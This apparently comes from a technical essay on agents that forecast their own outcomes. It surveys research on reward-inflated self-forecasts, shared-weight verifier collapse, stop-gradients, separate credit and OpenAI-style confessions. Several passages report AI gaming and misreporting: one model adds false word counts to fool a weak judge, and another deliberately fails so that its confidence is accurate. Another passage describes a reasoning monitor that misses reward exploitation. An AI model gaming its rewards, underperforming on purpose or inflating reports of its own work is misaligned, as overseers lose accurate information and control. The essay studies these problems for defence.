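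The term with $\log \pi_\theta$, which corresponds to the database agent's plan term, makes highly graded answers more likely. The term with $\nabla_\theta R_\theta$, which corresponds to the agent's forecast term, raises the grades of answers the model already writes. If the verifier is a separate model, its grades don't depend on $\theta$, so the second term is zero.

It is unclear whether the run without safeguards included the grade-raising term. The model writes its verdict as text, so the term enters the update only if the training software rewards the verdict's tokens as well as the answer's. Dash and colleagues write that they optimized the generator and verifier "jointly" on the verifier's own reward signal, which suggests that the run included the term. But they give a step-by-step algorithm only for the version with safeguards, where the checklist reward is used to train the answers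 and other signals are used to train the verdicts.

The experiment's implications for remedies depend on this detail. If the reward trained the verdict tokens, the collapse happened because the model was trained to inflate its verdicts, and masking those tokens would have removed the reward's direct effect on them. If the reward trained only the answers, the verdicts changed through spillover, and masking would not have helped.

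Another run helps separate the two causes. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B with a frozen copy of its initial version as the verifier. The copy started with the same tendencies as the policy, but training could not make it more lenient. After 200 steps the IFEval score was 73.83%, almost unchanged from the start. Shared blind spots may explain why the model failed to improve, but they did not produce a large fall in this run. The much lower score with shared weights, 55.1%, suggests that changes to the verifier caused the fall. The comparison is rough because the shared-weights score comes from step 400 and the frozen-verifier score from step 200.

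### Keeping the verdicts honest

Dash and colleagues then added four safeguards to the run with shared weights.

The model judges every checklist item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are yes, which means all three votes out of three or at least six out of eight. Repeated voting reduces random error, but it doesn't help when most of the votes are wrong in the same direction.

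Labelled examples give the verifier an independent training signal. Each example contains an answer, a checklist question and the correct verdict, and the model receives a reward when its own verdict matches the correct one.

Replay adds answers from the current policy so that the verifier trains on the kind of text it has to grade. The model's own votes determine the labels for these answers. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5% are, and the software discards the rest. Replay can therefore reinforce any mistake that most of the votes share.

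Finally, a penalty discourages yes votes on answers that fail at least one item. It applies to every item in such an answer that received any yes vote, so it also penalizes correct approvals. In the Paris example, if an answer had three good bullet points but used the word "travel", the verifier would be penalized for correctly approving the bullet points. The penalty also disappears if the verifier approves every item, because no answer then counts as a failure. Only the labelled examples would then push the verdicts back down.

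The full objective is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{gen} + \lambda_v \mathcal{J}_{ver} - \lambda_p \mathcal{J}_{part}$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{gen}$ is the checklist reward for the answers, $\mathcal{J}_{ver}$ is how often the verdicts match the labels, and $\mathcal{J}_{part}$ is how often the model votes yes on the penalized items. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the label training and the penalty.

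The table compares the results, which come from runs of very different lengths.

| Verifier during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.89% |
| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.83% |
| Shared weights, labelled examples, 3 votes, $\lambda_p = 0.5$ | 100 | 74.77% |
| The same with $\lambda_p = 0.1$ | 100 | 75.56% |
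| Shared weights, labelled examples and replay, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27% |
| Shared weights, labelled examples and replay, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.00% |
| Rule-checking program | 500 | 88.92% |

With the safeguards, the model improved by up to 3 points instead of getting worse. But these runs stopped after 100 steps, so they don't show whether the verdicts would have stayed reliable for 400 steps. The runs with outside verifiers had at least twice as many steps, which may also explain part of the gap in results.

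The differences between the safeguarded runs are less than a point each. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting, so differences this small are weak evidence about which safeguard matters most. All four runs used labelled examples, and they list the need for them as a limitation. The database agent's developers would have no labelled examples for a new type of migration until the first 90 days had passed.

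Forecasts may also be harder to keep unbiased than verdicts, because the plan doesn't contain the evidence for a forecast. A small pilot in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) is consistent with this. An agent repeatedly revised a piece of work, and a user simulator that the agent could not access measured the effect of each change. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought no improvement or a decline.

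Park and Choi also tried a stricter judge, which read the whole artifact, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the cycles it accepted had still made things worse. These mistaken approvals disappeared on a different task, where the judge could check success from the artifact itself. Park and Choi are independent researchers, and their paper is a preliminary draft. They did not train the agent's weights, so the agent's claims reflect ordinary overconfidence rather than inflation learned through training.

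### How far agents overestimate their own work

OWE-Bench, the set of long engineering tasks by Cole and colleagues, is a good test of forecasting because agents must predict how their work will perform in conditions they haven't seen. In one task, an agent designs an electric aircraft, and a simulator flies it on 34 hidden flights with different missions, winds and build conditions.

After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the task instructions and the run's log in a fresh call, without tools. They asked it to forecast the score on the hidden cases, with an 80% range, and the score on the cases the agent could use during the run. In the prompt, they pointed out the contrast between the two kinds of cases and asked for the main risk, which should have made the forecasts more cautious. They fixed their analysis plan before reading any forecasts.

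The average forecast was higher than the average hidden score, by an amount that ranged from 13 points out of 100 for a model called Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The hidden score fell below the model's 80% range in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%.

Most of the error came from overestimating how well the work would perform in new conditions. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the models forecast a drop of only 5.5 points. That gap accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points of average excess. The other 9 or so must come from overestimating performance on the provided cases. The largest errors were on two tasks with hidden cases from new machines or new regions, where the forecasts averaged 75 to 82 and the actual scores 24 to 33.

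In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalize, but the forecasts for those runs were as far off as those for the other runs. Estimates that agents made during the runs were 25 points too high.

The forecasts were still useful for ranking. Cole and colleagues ran each model eight times on each task, and picking the run with the highest forecast captured 41% of the improvement that always picking the best run would have given. Picking by the score on the provided cases captured 50%. So an evaluator could use these forecasts to choose between designs, but would have little reason to trust their exact values.

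The results don't show why the models were optimistic, because Cole and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare ways of training them. They suggest that some agents fit the provided cases too closely because training may reward passing the tests an agent can see. They say they haven't tested this, and it would be a different mechanism from rewarding forecasts. Choosing runs by their forecasts can't explain the bias, because the average doesn't depend on such a choice. But each agent chose which version of its work to submit, and may have picked one that happened to do well on the provided cases.

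Agents are also too optimistic before they start. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the excess grew to 15 and 41 points. Such a forecast is informative only if the model hasn't already solved the task in hidden reasoning, so the experiment on short Python tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* used only models that had no hidden reasoning or had it switched off.

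The estimates also depend on when and how the model is asked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports tests of three models on 100 software tasks, in which a second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success. The table shows the average estimate minus the true success rate, in percentage points.

| When the model gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
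|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After reading the finished patch | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After looking for bugs in the patch | +26 | +40 | +20 |

Three-quarters of the way through, Claude underestimated the agent's chance of success, so self-assessment is not always optimistic. But the decline in its estimates was little help in predicting the outcome, because they fell by about the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail.

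A lower average estimate can therefore be misleading. Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for broken ones. Its bias shrank, but it became no better at telling good patches from bad. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates removed more of the calibration error than asking the model to look for bugs did.

### Separating the sources of optimism

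Almost all the average estimates in these studies were too high, one by 77 points, even though none of the studies rewarded forecasts. To find out how much of a high forecast comes from rewarding it, the database agent's developers would have to measure how the bias changes, which three comparisons can help them do.

**Developers can compare earlier and later checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on the same plans.** Suppose they keep 100 plans from early in training and 100 from late in training, and that 70 of the early plans and 75 of the late ones ran for 90 days without an outage. They ask an early and a late checkpoint to forecast the outcomes of all 200. The average forecasts below are invented.

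| Plans | Actual success rate | Early checkpoint's forecast | Late checkpoint's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early in training | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| From late in training | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The bias grew by 0.15, from $0.74 - 0.70 = 0.04$ at the start to $0.94 - 0.75 = 0.19$ at the end. Both checkpoints forecast the same early plans, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.86 on those plans must come from a change in the forecaster, which accounts for 0.12 of the increase.

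The early checkpoint's forecasts rise by 0.08 between the early and late plans, but the success rate rises by only 0.05. The remaining 0.03 is a selection effect. The policy has learned to write plans whose success even the early checkpoint overestimates.

The developers can measure the change in the forecaster without waiting for any outcomes. For a given plan, the outcome $y$ is the same whichever checkpoint makes the forecast, so it cancels:

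$$(q_{late} - y) - (q_{early} - y) = q_{late} - q_{early}$$

The developers could run this check every day during training. It would not show whether the later forecasts were more accurate, because a model that had been too pessimistic would also raise its forecasts as it learned. To measure accuracy, they need some old plans with known outcomes.

Researchers also need a control run that is identical except that the forecast earns no reward. If forecasts for the early plans rise by 0.03 in the control run and by 0.12 in the main run, rewarding the forecast accounts for about 0.09 of the rise.

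*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses both parts of this design, although its training rewards accurate rather than high confidence. Some tests evaluate a model on the same recorded episodes before and after training. In others, an agent acts in a simulated household and states its confidence at every step. Before training, its average confidence was 0.475, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to episodes that succeeded. In the control run, the agent was rewarded for completing the task and for stating its confidence in the right format, whatever the number. Its calibration error barely changed, from 0.419 to 0.429.

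That was a single run with a small model. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on correctness alone worsened calibration. The side effects of ordinary training seem to vary, so each experiment needs its own control.

The same comparison could clarify what happened in *Soft-SVeRL*. Researchers could have the step-400 checkpoint judge answers generated before training and count how often it approves requirements that the rule-checking program marks as failed. A higher rate than before training would show that the verifier itself had become more lenient. Repeating the run with the verdict tokens masked would show how much of the increase came from rewarding the verdicts and how much from spillover.

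**One experiment compares chosen plans with randomly drawn plans.** The agent drafts four plans for each request and forecasts the result of each. For a random half of the requests, the developers carry out the plan with the highest forecast. For the other half, they carry out one of the four at random. In the random group, the average of $q - y$, the forecast minus the actual result, is the forecaster's bias on ordinary drafts. Any additional bias in the highest-forecast group is the effect of selection.

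This comparison needs many real outcomes because each one is only a 0 or a 1. With a success rate near 70%, it would take about 170 migrations in each group to distinguish a difference of 0.10 from chance (by two standard errors), and nearly 1,900 to distinguish a difference of 0.03. The developers would also have to carry out some plans that the forecaster rated poorly, which may be unacceptable for a company's main database but reasonable on test systems.

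Cole and colleagues made a related comparison, using scores on the provided cases instead of forecasts. The runs with the best provided-case scores averaged 32.2 on the hidden cases, against 25.8 for randomly drawn runs, so choosing by an inflated score still improved the results. It helped less on tasks where the scores were more inflated, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between the inflation and the share of the possible improvement captured. Their data could also show the selection effect for forecasts, because 272 of the 294 model-task combinations have a forecast for all eight runs.

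The developers show the agent a plan and tell it, at random, either that it wrote the plan or that another model did. Because the plan is identical in both cases, a difference in the average forecast measures the agent's favouritism toward its own work. The developers don't need to observe the plan's outcome to make this comparison.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports a similar experiment, but its two judges rated different patches instead of the same patch under two labels. The GPT judge gave GPT's patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Suppose both judges considered GPT's patches better by $d$ points and added the same bonus $f$ to their own side's patches. Then $d + f = 23$ and $d - f = 19$, which gives $d = 21$ and $f = 2$. On that assumption, both judges preferred GPT's patches and favoured their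 own side only slightly. The estimate is rough because each comparison had only 25 patches, and the two judges may not favour their own side equally.

A label might have no effect because the model recognizes its own writing whatever the label says. Even if the model really does treat all authors alike, joint training might have raised its forecasts for every plan. Developers can check this by repeating the test on early and late checkpoints. If the effect of the label grows, training has taught the model to favour plans it believes are its own, and hiding the author might reduce the bias. If forecasts for other models' plans rise as much as forecasts for its own, hiding the author won't help.

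## Stop-gradients and separate credit for action and forecast

If rewarding the forecast inflates it, developers can try to prevent the reward from updating whatever produces the forecast. The right method depends on whether the forecast is a number that a network computes or text that a language model writes.

### When the forecast is a computed number

Suppose the database agent's forecaster is a network that takes a plan as input and outputs a probability, and the training software adjusts the network to raise that probability. The network computes a score $z$ and converts it with the logistic function, $q = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A forecast of 0.80 corresponds to a score of 1.39, where the derivative of $q$ with respect to $z$ is $q(1-q) = 0.16$. If the software adjusts the score directly with a step size of 1, one update raises the forecast to 0.82 and ten raise it to 0.92, even though the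 plan hasn't changed.

A stop-gradient prevents this. In the pseudocode below, the software changes the weights to lower `loss`.

```
# Before: the reward also trains the forecaster
q = forecaster(request, plan)
advantage = stop_gradient(q) - average_q
loss = -advantage * log_prob(plan) - q

# After: the reward trains only the policy
q = stop_gradient(forecaster(request, plan))
advantage = q - average_q
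loss = -advantage * log_prob(plan) - q
```

In both versions, the `log_prob(plan)` term makes plans with above-average forecasts more likely. Before the change, the final `- q` also lets training lower the loss by adjusting the forecaster to output a higher `q`. After the change, `q` is treated as a constant, so the final `- q` has zero gradient and can be deleted.

Some actions are numbers too, such as the speed at which the agent copies data. The software can then calculate how the forecast changes with the speed and adjust the policy accordingly. A stop-gradient on $q$ would cut that path as well, and the policy would learn nothing from it. The solution is to hold the forecaster's weights $\phi$ fixed but let the derivative pass through its calculation to the action $a$:

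$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial q_\phi(s, a)}{\partial a} \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \Delta\phi = 0$$

### How Dreamer agents separate the losses

The best-known working example is the Dreamer line, which includes the DreamerV3 agent that Mete, Sheikh and colleagues made optimistic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard design, in which real data trains the world model, while imagined episodes train the actor (the policy) and the critic, which estimates future reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the world model's losses measure how well it reconstructs observations and predicts recorded rewards and the next state. Imagining higher rewards doesn't lower any of these losses.

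Related agents differ in whether they train the actor with gradients passed through the world model. In *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025), no gradient from the actor or critic passes through the world model. *DreamFormer* (2026), which trains robots to follow language instructions, passes the actor's gradients through the world model but keeps the model fixed during that stage. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) also passes gradients through the model and names DreamerV3 as an agent that does not.

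*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent whose training goes further by freezing most of the network. The world model first learns from recorded Minecraft videos. The researchers then add small output networks, called heads, which predict actions and rewards from the recordings. Finally, the policy is trained on episodes generated by the world model. This last phase changes only the policy head and a value head (the critic), while the large transformer that makes the predictions stays frozen. The policy's loss uses the log-probabilities of its actions and the sign of each advantage, so it needs no derivative through the world model.

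According to a footnote in the paper, training the whole transformer in the last phase, instead of freezing the shared network, helped slightly but took more compute. It also required keeping the losses for dynamics, rewards and the original policy, to preserve those functions. So when the policy and forecaster share weights that are still being trained, Hafner and colleagues rely on continued training to preserve the forecaster. For the database agent, the data for this continued training would be completed migrations.

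Dreamer 4 also prevents the world model from accessing the current task. The model's predictions of the next frames can depend on the actions but not directly on the goal, so it cannot simply learn to predict diamonds whenever the task is to find diamonds.

None of this removes the selection effect, which can occur even with a fixed world model. Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and obtained diamonds in the real game, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its world model's errors were therefore small enough for the policy to remain useful, but the result doesn't measure how optimistic the predictions were.

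### Why a stop-gradient does nothing to a written forecast

When a language model writes "0.80", the training software reads the digits from the finished text. The model sampled those digits, so there is no derivative from the number back to the weights. The policy gradient already treats the reward as a constant, so adding a stop-gradient would not change the update.

The upward pressure on forecasts comes instead from the forecast term, where the shared advantage multiplies the log-probability of the forecast's tokens. Developers have to change that multiplier to reduce the pressure.

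They can do so with two losses. Let $\mathcal{T}_a$ be the positions of the plan's tokens, $\mathcal{T}_f$ the positions of the forecast's tokens, and $z_t$ the token at position $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{plan} = -A^{grade} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_a} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid s, z_{<t})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{forecast} = -A^{acc} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_f} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid s, z_{<t})$$

$A^{grade}$ is the advantage computed from the evaluator's grade, and $A^{acc}$ is the one computed from an accuracy score, such as $-(q - y)^2$. Developers train on $\mathcal{L}_{plan}$ alone under loss masking and on the sum of both losses under separate credit.

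In the earlier example, an agent writes the same plan four times with four different forecasts. Suppose developers have run that migration on many test systems and know that it succeeds 70% of the time, so they can score each forecast by its squared distance from 0.70. The table gives the number that multiplies the forecast's log-probability under each method.

| Forecast | Shared reward, $r = q$ | Loss masking | Separate accuracy score |
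|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 0.70 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.015 |
| 0.80 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.025 |

The shared reward favours 0.90, while the accuracy score favours 0.70. The accuracy numbers are small, but common algorithms divide advantages by their spread, which removes the difference in scale. Masking does not change the forecasts, including any overconfidence the model started with. Separate credit can correct that overconfidence, but only if developers have something to score the forecasts against.

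### Experiments with separate rewards

Two groups tested separate credit on questions with checkable answers, where the "forecast" is the model's stated confidence in its own answer.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems and then state its confidence. Correctness determined the reward for the reasoning and answer tokens. The reward for the confidence tokens was the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. That target combined whether the answer was correct with the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that were correct. With the rewards separated, accuracy averaged 60.8% and calibration error 0.128 over five benchmarks, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

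Damani and colleagues' method gives the whole output a single reward, correctness minus the Brier score. In this comparison, it did nearly as well on calibration (0.139) but reached only 56.5% accuracy. They had reported that the method improves calibration while maintaining accuracy, so whether a single reward lowers accuracy may depend on the model and the problems.

The theory behind Ma and colleagues' confidence reward assumes a proper scoring rule, but the reward uses absolute distance, which is not proper when the target is a single right-or-wrong result. If a model cannot tell which of its answers are right and 70% of them are, a confidence of 0.70 is off by 0.42 on average and a confidence of 1.00 by only 0.30. The target also includes the share of correct attempts, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. With equal weight on both parts, the target would be about 0.85 for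 a correct answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, and the best-scoring confidence would be 0.85, still above the true rate of 0.70. Separate credit keeps the evaluator's grade from affecting the forecast, but a badly chosen accuracy score can still make the forecast too high.

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model state its confidence before answering. They penalized the squared difference between that confidence and the share of correct answers in the group. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and compared applying the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens with applying both rewards to the entire response.

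| Test | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, whole response | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.90% | 52.75% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Code | 77.49% | 77.41% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Factual questions | 28.95% | 29.20% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Separation made both accuracy and calibration slightly worse on mathematics, the kind of problem used in training, and clearly improved calibration only on code. The evidence for separation is therefore that one gain in a new domain and Ma and colleagues' larger gain in mathematics.

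Neither comparison tests the database agent's main problem, which is being rewarded for high forecasts whether or not they are accurate. Even the unseparated versions rewarded correct answers and accurate confidence. The comparisons therefore measure how much two reasonable objectives interfere with each other, but not how much separation reduces trained inflation. A direct test would reward high forecasts in two runs that differ only in whether the forecast tokens are masked.

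Developers also need to know which tokens belong to the forecast. The agent's output might end with "0.80" but describe the migration as "low-risk" in its second paragraph, and a mask over the digits would miss that phrase. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) offers an automatic method for outputs scored with several rewards. The software replays the response twice, once with and once without the information that one reward's checker uses, such as a reference answer. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the replays receive most of that reward's credit. Because the method divides credit by relevance and doesn't block it completely, some of the evaluator's grade could still reach the forecast.

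### Shared weights

Masking doesn't prevent spillover through shared weights. For example, if evaluators prefer plans written in a confident tone, training toward that tone may also raise the probabilities the model states.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, training that makes right answers more likely also raises its average confidence. They conclude that, for an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy works against calibration. But their calculation holds accuracy fixed while confidence rises. If accuracy rises faster than confidence, the gap between them shrinks.

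In their own experiments, training Qwen3-8B on correctness alone increased overconfidence by one measure and reduced it by another. When they calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave its tokens, the typical excess of confidence over accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362. When the model wrote its confidence as a number, the excess fell from 0.426 to 0.363, while accuracy on those runs rose from 46.4% to 57.4%.

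That makes spillover hard to predict for the database agent, so developers who mask its forecasts would still have to compare early and late checkpoints on the same plans. They could also follow Dreamer 4 and freeze the shared network, though a policy that can change only a small output head has less room to improve.

### Reasoning that comes before both outputs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the database agent reasons first, then writes a plan and a forecast, the reasoning affects both, so developers have to decide which reward to apply to the reasoning.

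Suppose the designers train the reasoning on the evaluator's grade, since good reasoning makes for good plans, and mask only the forecast. The agent writes the same plan in every draft. In half of the drafts it first looks for ways the migration could fail and then forecasts 0.70, and in the other half it skips this check and forecasts 0.90. Because the reward equals the forecast ($r = q$), the average reward is 0.80, so drafts without the check have an advantage of +0.10 and drafts with it have −0.10. If training raises the share of drafts without the check from 50% to 90%, the average forecast rises from 0.80 to 0.88, even though the forecast that follows each kind of reasoning is unchanged and its tokens were masked from every update.

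Masking the reasoning as well would stop this, but the reward would then no longer train the agent to reason better about plans. A compromise is to have the agent reason once before the plan and again before the forecast, and to train the second passage of reasoning only on accuracy. The forecast could still depend on the first passage, which the agent keeps in its context.

Reading the model's reasoning is also an unreliable check. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, similar to a forecaster's, the model scored two responses that people had rated equally good, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. Training rewarded it for giving 0.9 to Gemini's and 0.1 to Claude's. By the end of training, at least 93% of its scores were closer to that split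 than to equal scores. A second language model read the reasoning and tried to detect the bias, but its success never exceeded 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The other two tasks rewarded responses that were too long and code that failed some of its tests. Averaged over all three tasks, the reading model flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. When models exceeded a word limit, their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. The reward in these experiments depended only on the final output, so training could bias the output without leaving signs in the reasoning. Developers of the database agent could likewise find careful, balanced reasoning followed by an inflated forecast.

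Yan and Hewitt's remedy makes the bias easier to see. They show a language model outputs that earned different rewards, ask it to infer what earns a higher reward, and add its description to the prompts during training. The trained models then mentioned the reward in their reasoning, and detection improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. For the database agent, the description might be "plans with higher stated probabilities earn more". The reward stays the same, so the agent still has a reason to inflate its stated probabilities.

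### Plans that raise their own forecasts

The agent can also raise a forecast by changing the wording of the plan, which the forecaster reads. Suppose half of the agent's drafts contain the sentence "This procedure has worked on similar systems", which is no truer of those drafts than of the others. Forecasts average 0.88 with the sentence and 0.80 without it. The average reward is 0.84, so drafts with the sentence have an advantage of +0.04, and the agent learns to include it. The mask doesn't prevent this because the sentence is part of the plan.

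Better credit assignment can't fix this bias. Plans improve only if their tokens get credit from the evaluator's grade, and that grade rises with the forecast. While both hold, the agent is rewarded for any wording that raises the forecast, whether or not it lowers the chance of an outage.

If the model writes its forecast before its plan, as in Li and colleagues' method, the plan can't influence the forecast. But the model doesn't yet know which plan it will write, so the forecast reflects its usual success on such requests. An evaluator could use that to decide whether to give the agent the job, but not to choose among four drafts.

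An accuracy score can also influence the action. Li and colleagues trained a model first to answer correctly and then only to state accurate confidence. In the second stage, its confidence reward rose while its answers became much shorter. When asked to find an unknown in a simple vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. It had made its confidence accurate by ensuring that it failed, presumably because the score also trained the answer's tokens. The database agent could similarly propose no changes and correctly forecast no migration outage.

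*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a less extreme version of this problem. When a badly designed formula rewarded answers and confidence together, models lost accuracy mainly on harder questions. Separate credit addresses this problem well because, if the forecast-accuracy score is applied only to the forecast's tokens, the agent earns nothing directly from choosing an easily predicted plan.

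### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

OpenAI's work on "confessions" separates the rewards more completely. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the company's original paper, describes a model that first answers a request and then, when asked, writes a report on its answer. In the report, the model lists the objectives the answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report changes the answer's reward, so a model that cheated can admit it and still keep the reward it earned by cheating.

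A model could in principle also deceive the confession judge, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating maximizes its reward for the answer. Suppose a lie in the confession would also succeed 50% of the time. An honest admission earns more reward if the judge can verify it more than 50% of the time, which should be easy when the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

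They tested the argument by using a deliberately weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put false word counts such as "(12)" after its sentences, and the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rule. Over the same training, the confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%, even though the same judge graded them.

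Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run, using tests unlike the training tasks. Training made the model much more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failed objective instead of saying it was unsure, but changed little when the model had not misbehaved. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms to avoid a restriction on its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't state that motive.

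These results support keeping a report's reward separate from the answer's reward, but they don't show how much inflation the separation prevents. Measuring that would require a comparison run in which a favourable confession increased the answer's reward, and the post doesn't describe one.

The method has a more basic limit for forecasts, because an evaluator who uses them to grade plans has to let them affect the reward. Confessions can be honest partly because they don't affect the answer's reward. Developers could ask the database agent for a separate forecast and use it only to monitor training, but they would still need another way to grade the plans.

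The judge would also have less evidence to check a forecast against. OpenAI's judge can compare a confession with the finished answer and needs no labelled examples, but a plan doesn't contain the evidence for its forecast. Barak and colleagues also found that models more often fail to confess when they are confused than when they broke a rule on purpose. Inflation learned in training is closer to confusion than to deliberate rule-breaking, so a model may fail to report it.

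Asking for a separate report may achieve little without the training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studies a self-report that a model is prompted to write in the same output as its answer. As the title indicates, the record repeated the account in the prose. A forecast field at the end of a migration plan could likewise restate the plan's optimism as a number.

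The confessing model uses the same weights for its answer and its confession, so training either output can affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is inactive while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't change the answers. Further training of the main model could still shift the reports, because the reporter runs on the main model's weights plus its own.

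Barak and colleagues regard the shared weights as a possible advantage. While confessing, the model can draw on the internal state it had when it wrote the answer, including considerations it never put into words. The researchers don't yet know how much this helps, and they propose testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's.

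## Separately trained forecasters

Developers can prevent spillover by giving the forecaster its own weights and training it only to predict an action's consequences. The evaluator's grade then updates only the policy.

### Predicting, judging and then training the policy

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's machinery with sequences of commands, most of them too complicated for people to follow. People can still judge a video of the result, so a separate predictor takes the current camera footage and a proposed sequence of commands and generates the footage that should come next. People judge these predicted videos, and the system searches for commands whose videos look good.

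The same scheme would work as follows for the database agent.

1. Developers collect records of finished migrations, each with the situation $s$, the plan $a$ and the events of the next 90 days, $\tau$.
2. They train a forecaster $f_\phi$ to predict the events from the situation and the plan. Its loss compares the prediction with the record, so it doesn't matter whether anyone liked the result.
3. The policy drafts a new plan, and the forecaster predicts what would follow, for example a data copy that finishes overnight, slow traffic on Monday and no outage.
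4. The evaluator reads this prediction before anyone carries out the plan, and gives it a grade $H$.
5. The grade updates the policy's weights $\theta$ and leaves the forecaster's weights $\phi$ alone.
6. When real outcomes arrive, the developers add them to the records and continue training the forecaster.

The two updates are

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \Delta\phi \propto \nabla_\phi \log f_\phi(\tau \mid s, a)$$

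The advantage $A$ comes from the evaluator's grade, and $f_\phi(\tau \mid s, a)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The grade appears only in the first update and the outcome only in the second.

Training the forecaster separately prevents the agent's training from inflating forecasts through shared weights. If the agent writes the same plan four times, as in the earlier example, a separate forecaster that computes a probability from the plan gives all four copies the same probability, so the update changes nothing.

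The developers also have to choose what the forecaster predicts. Christiano and colleagues consider asking an AI to predict how happy people will be with a plan's results, but warn that manipulating those people may be easier than getting good results. For example, a forecaster trained to predict the operations team's satisfaction after 90 days would give a high forecast to a plan that hides slow queries from the team's dashboard. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people should not judge a possible future they are living in. In the scheme above, today's evaluator judges the predicted events.

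### Training both models on the same experience

*OBSSPEC* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses separate losses of this kind, but its purpose is to speed up the training of agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a terminal. These agents spent 47% of their time waiting for commands to run. While a command runs, a small separate model predicts its output, and the policy starts working on its next step from the prediction. When the real output arrives, the software keeps that work only if the prediction matched exactly.

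Each attempt at a task supplies training data for both the policy and the predictor. The policy learns from a reward based on tests of the finished work, and the predictions are never part of that reward. The predictor learns from the real command outputs, and its loss is computed only on the tokens of those outputs.

The predictor has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 or 32 billion for the policies. It matched the real output exactly in 66% of attempts and took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds to run the command. It was right 97% of the time for the command that creates a directory, which normally prints nothing, but almost never for the one that prints the date and time. The time agents spent on a task fell by 9% for the smaller policy and 14% for the larger one.

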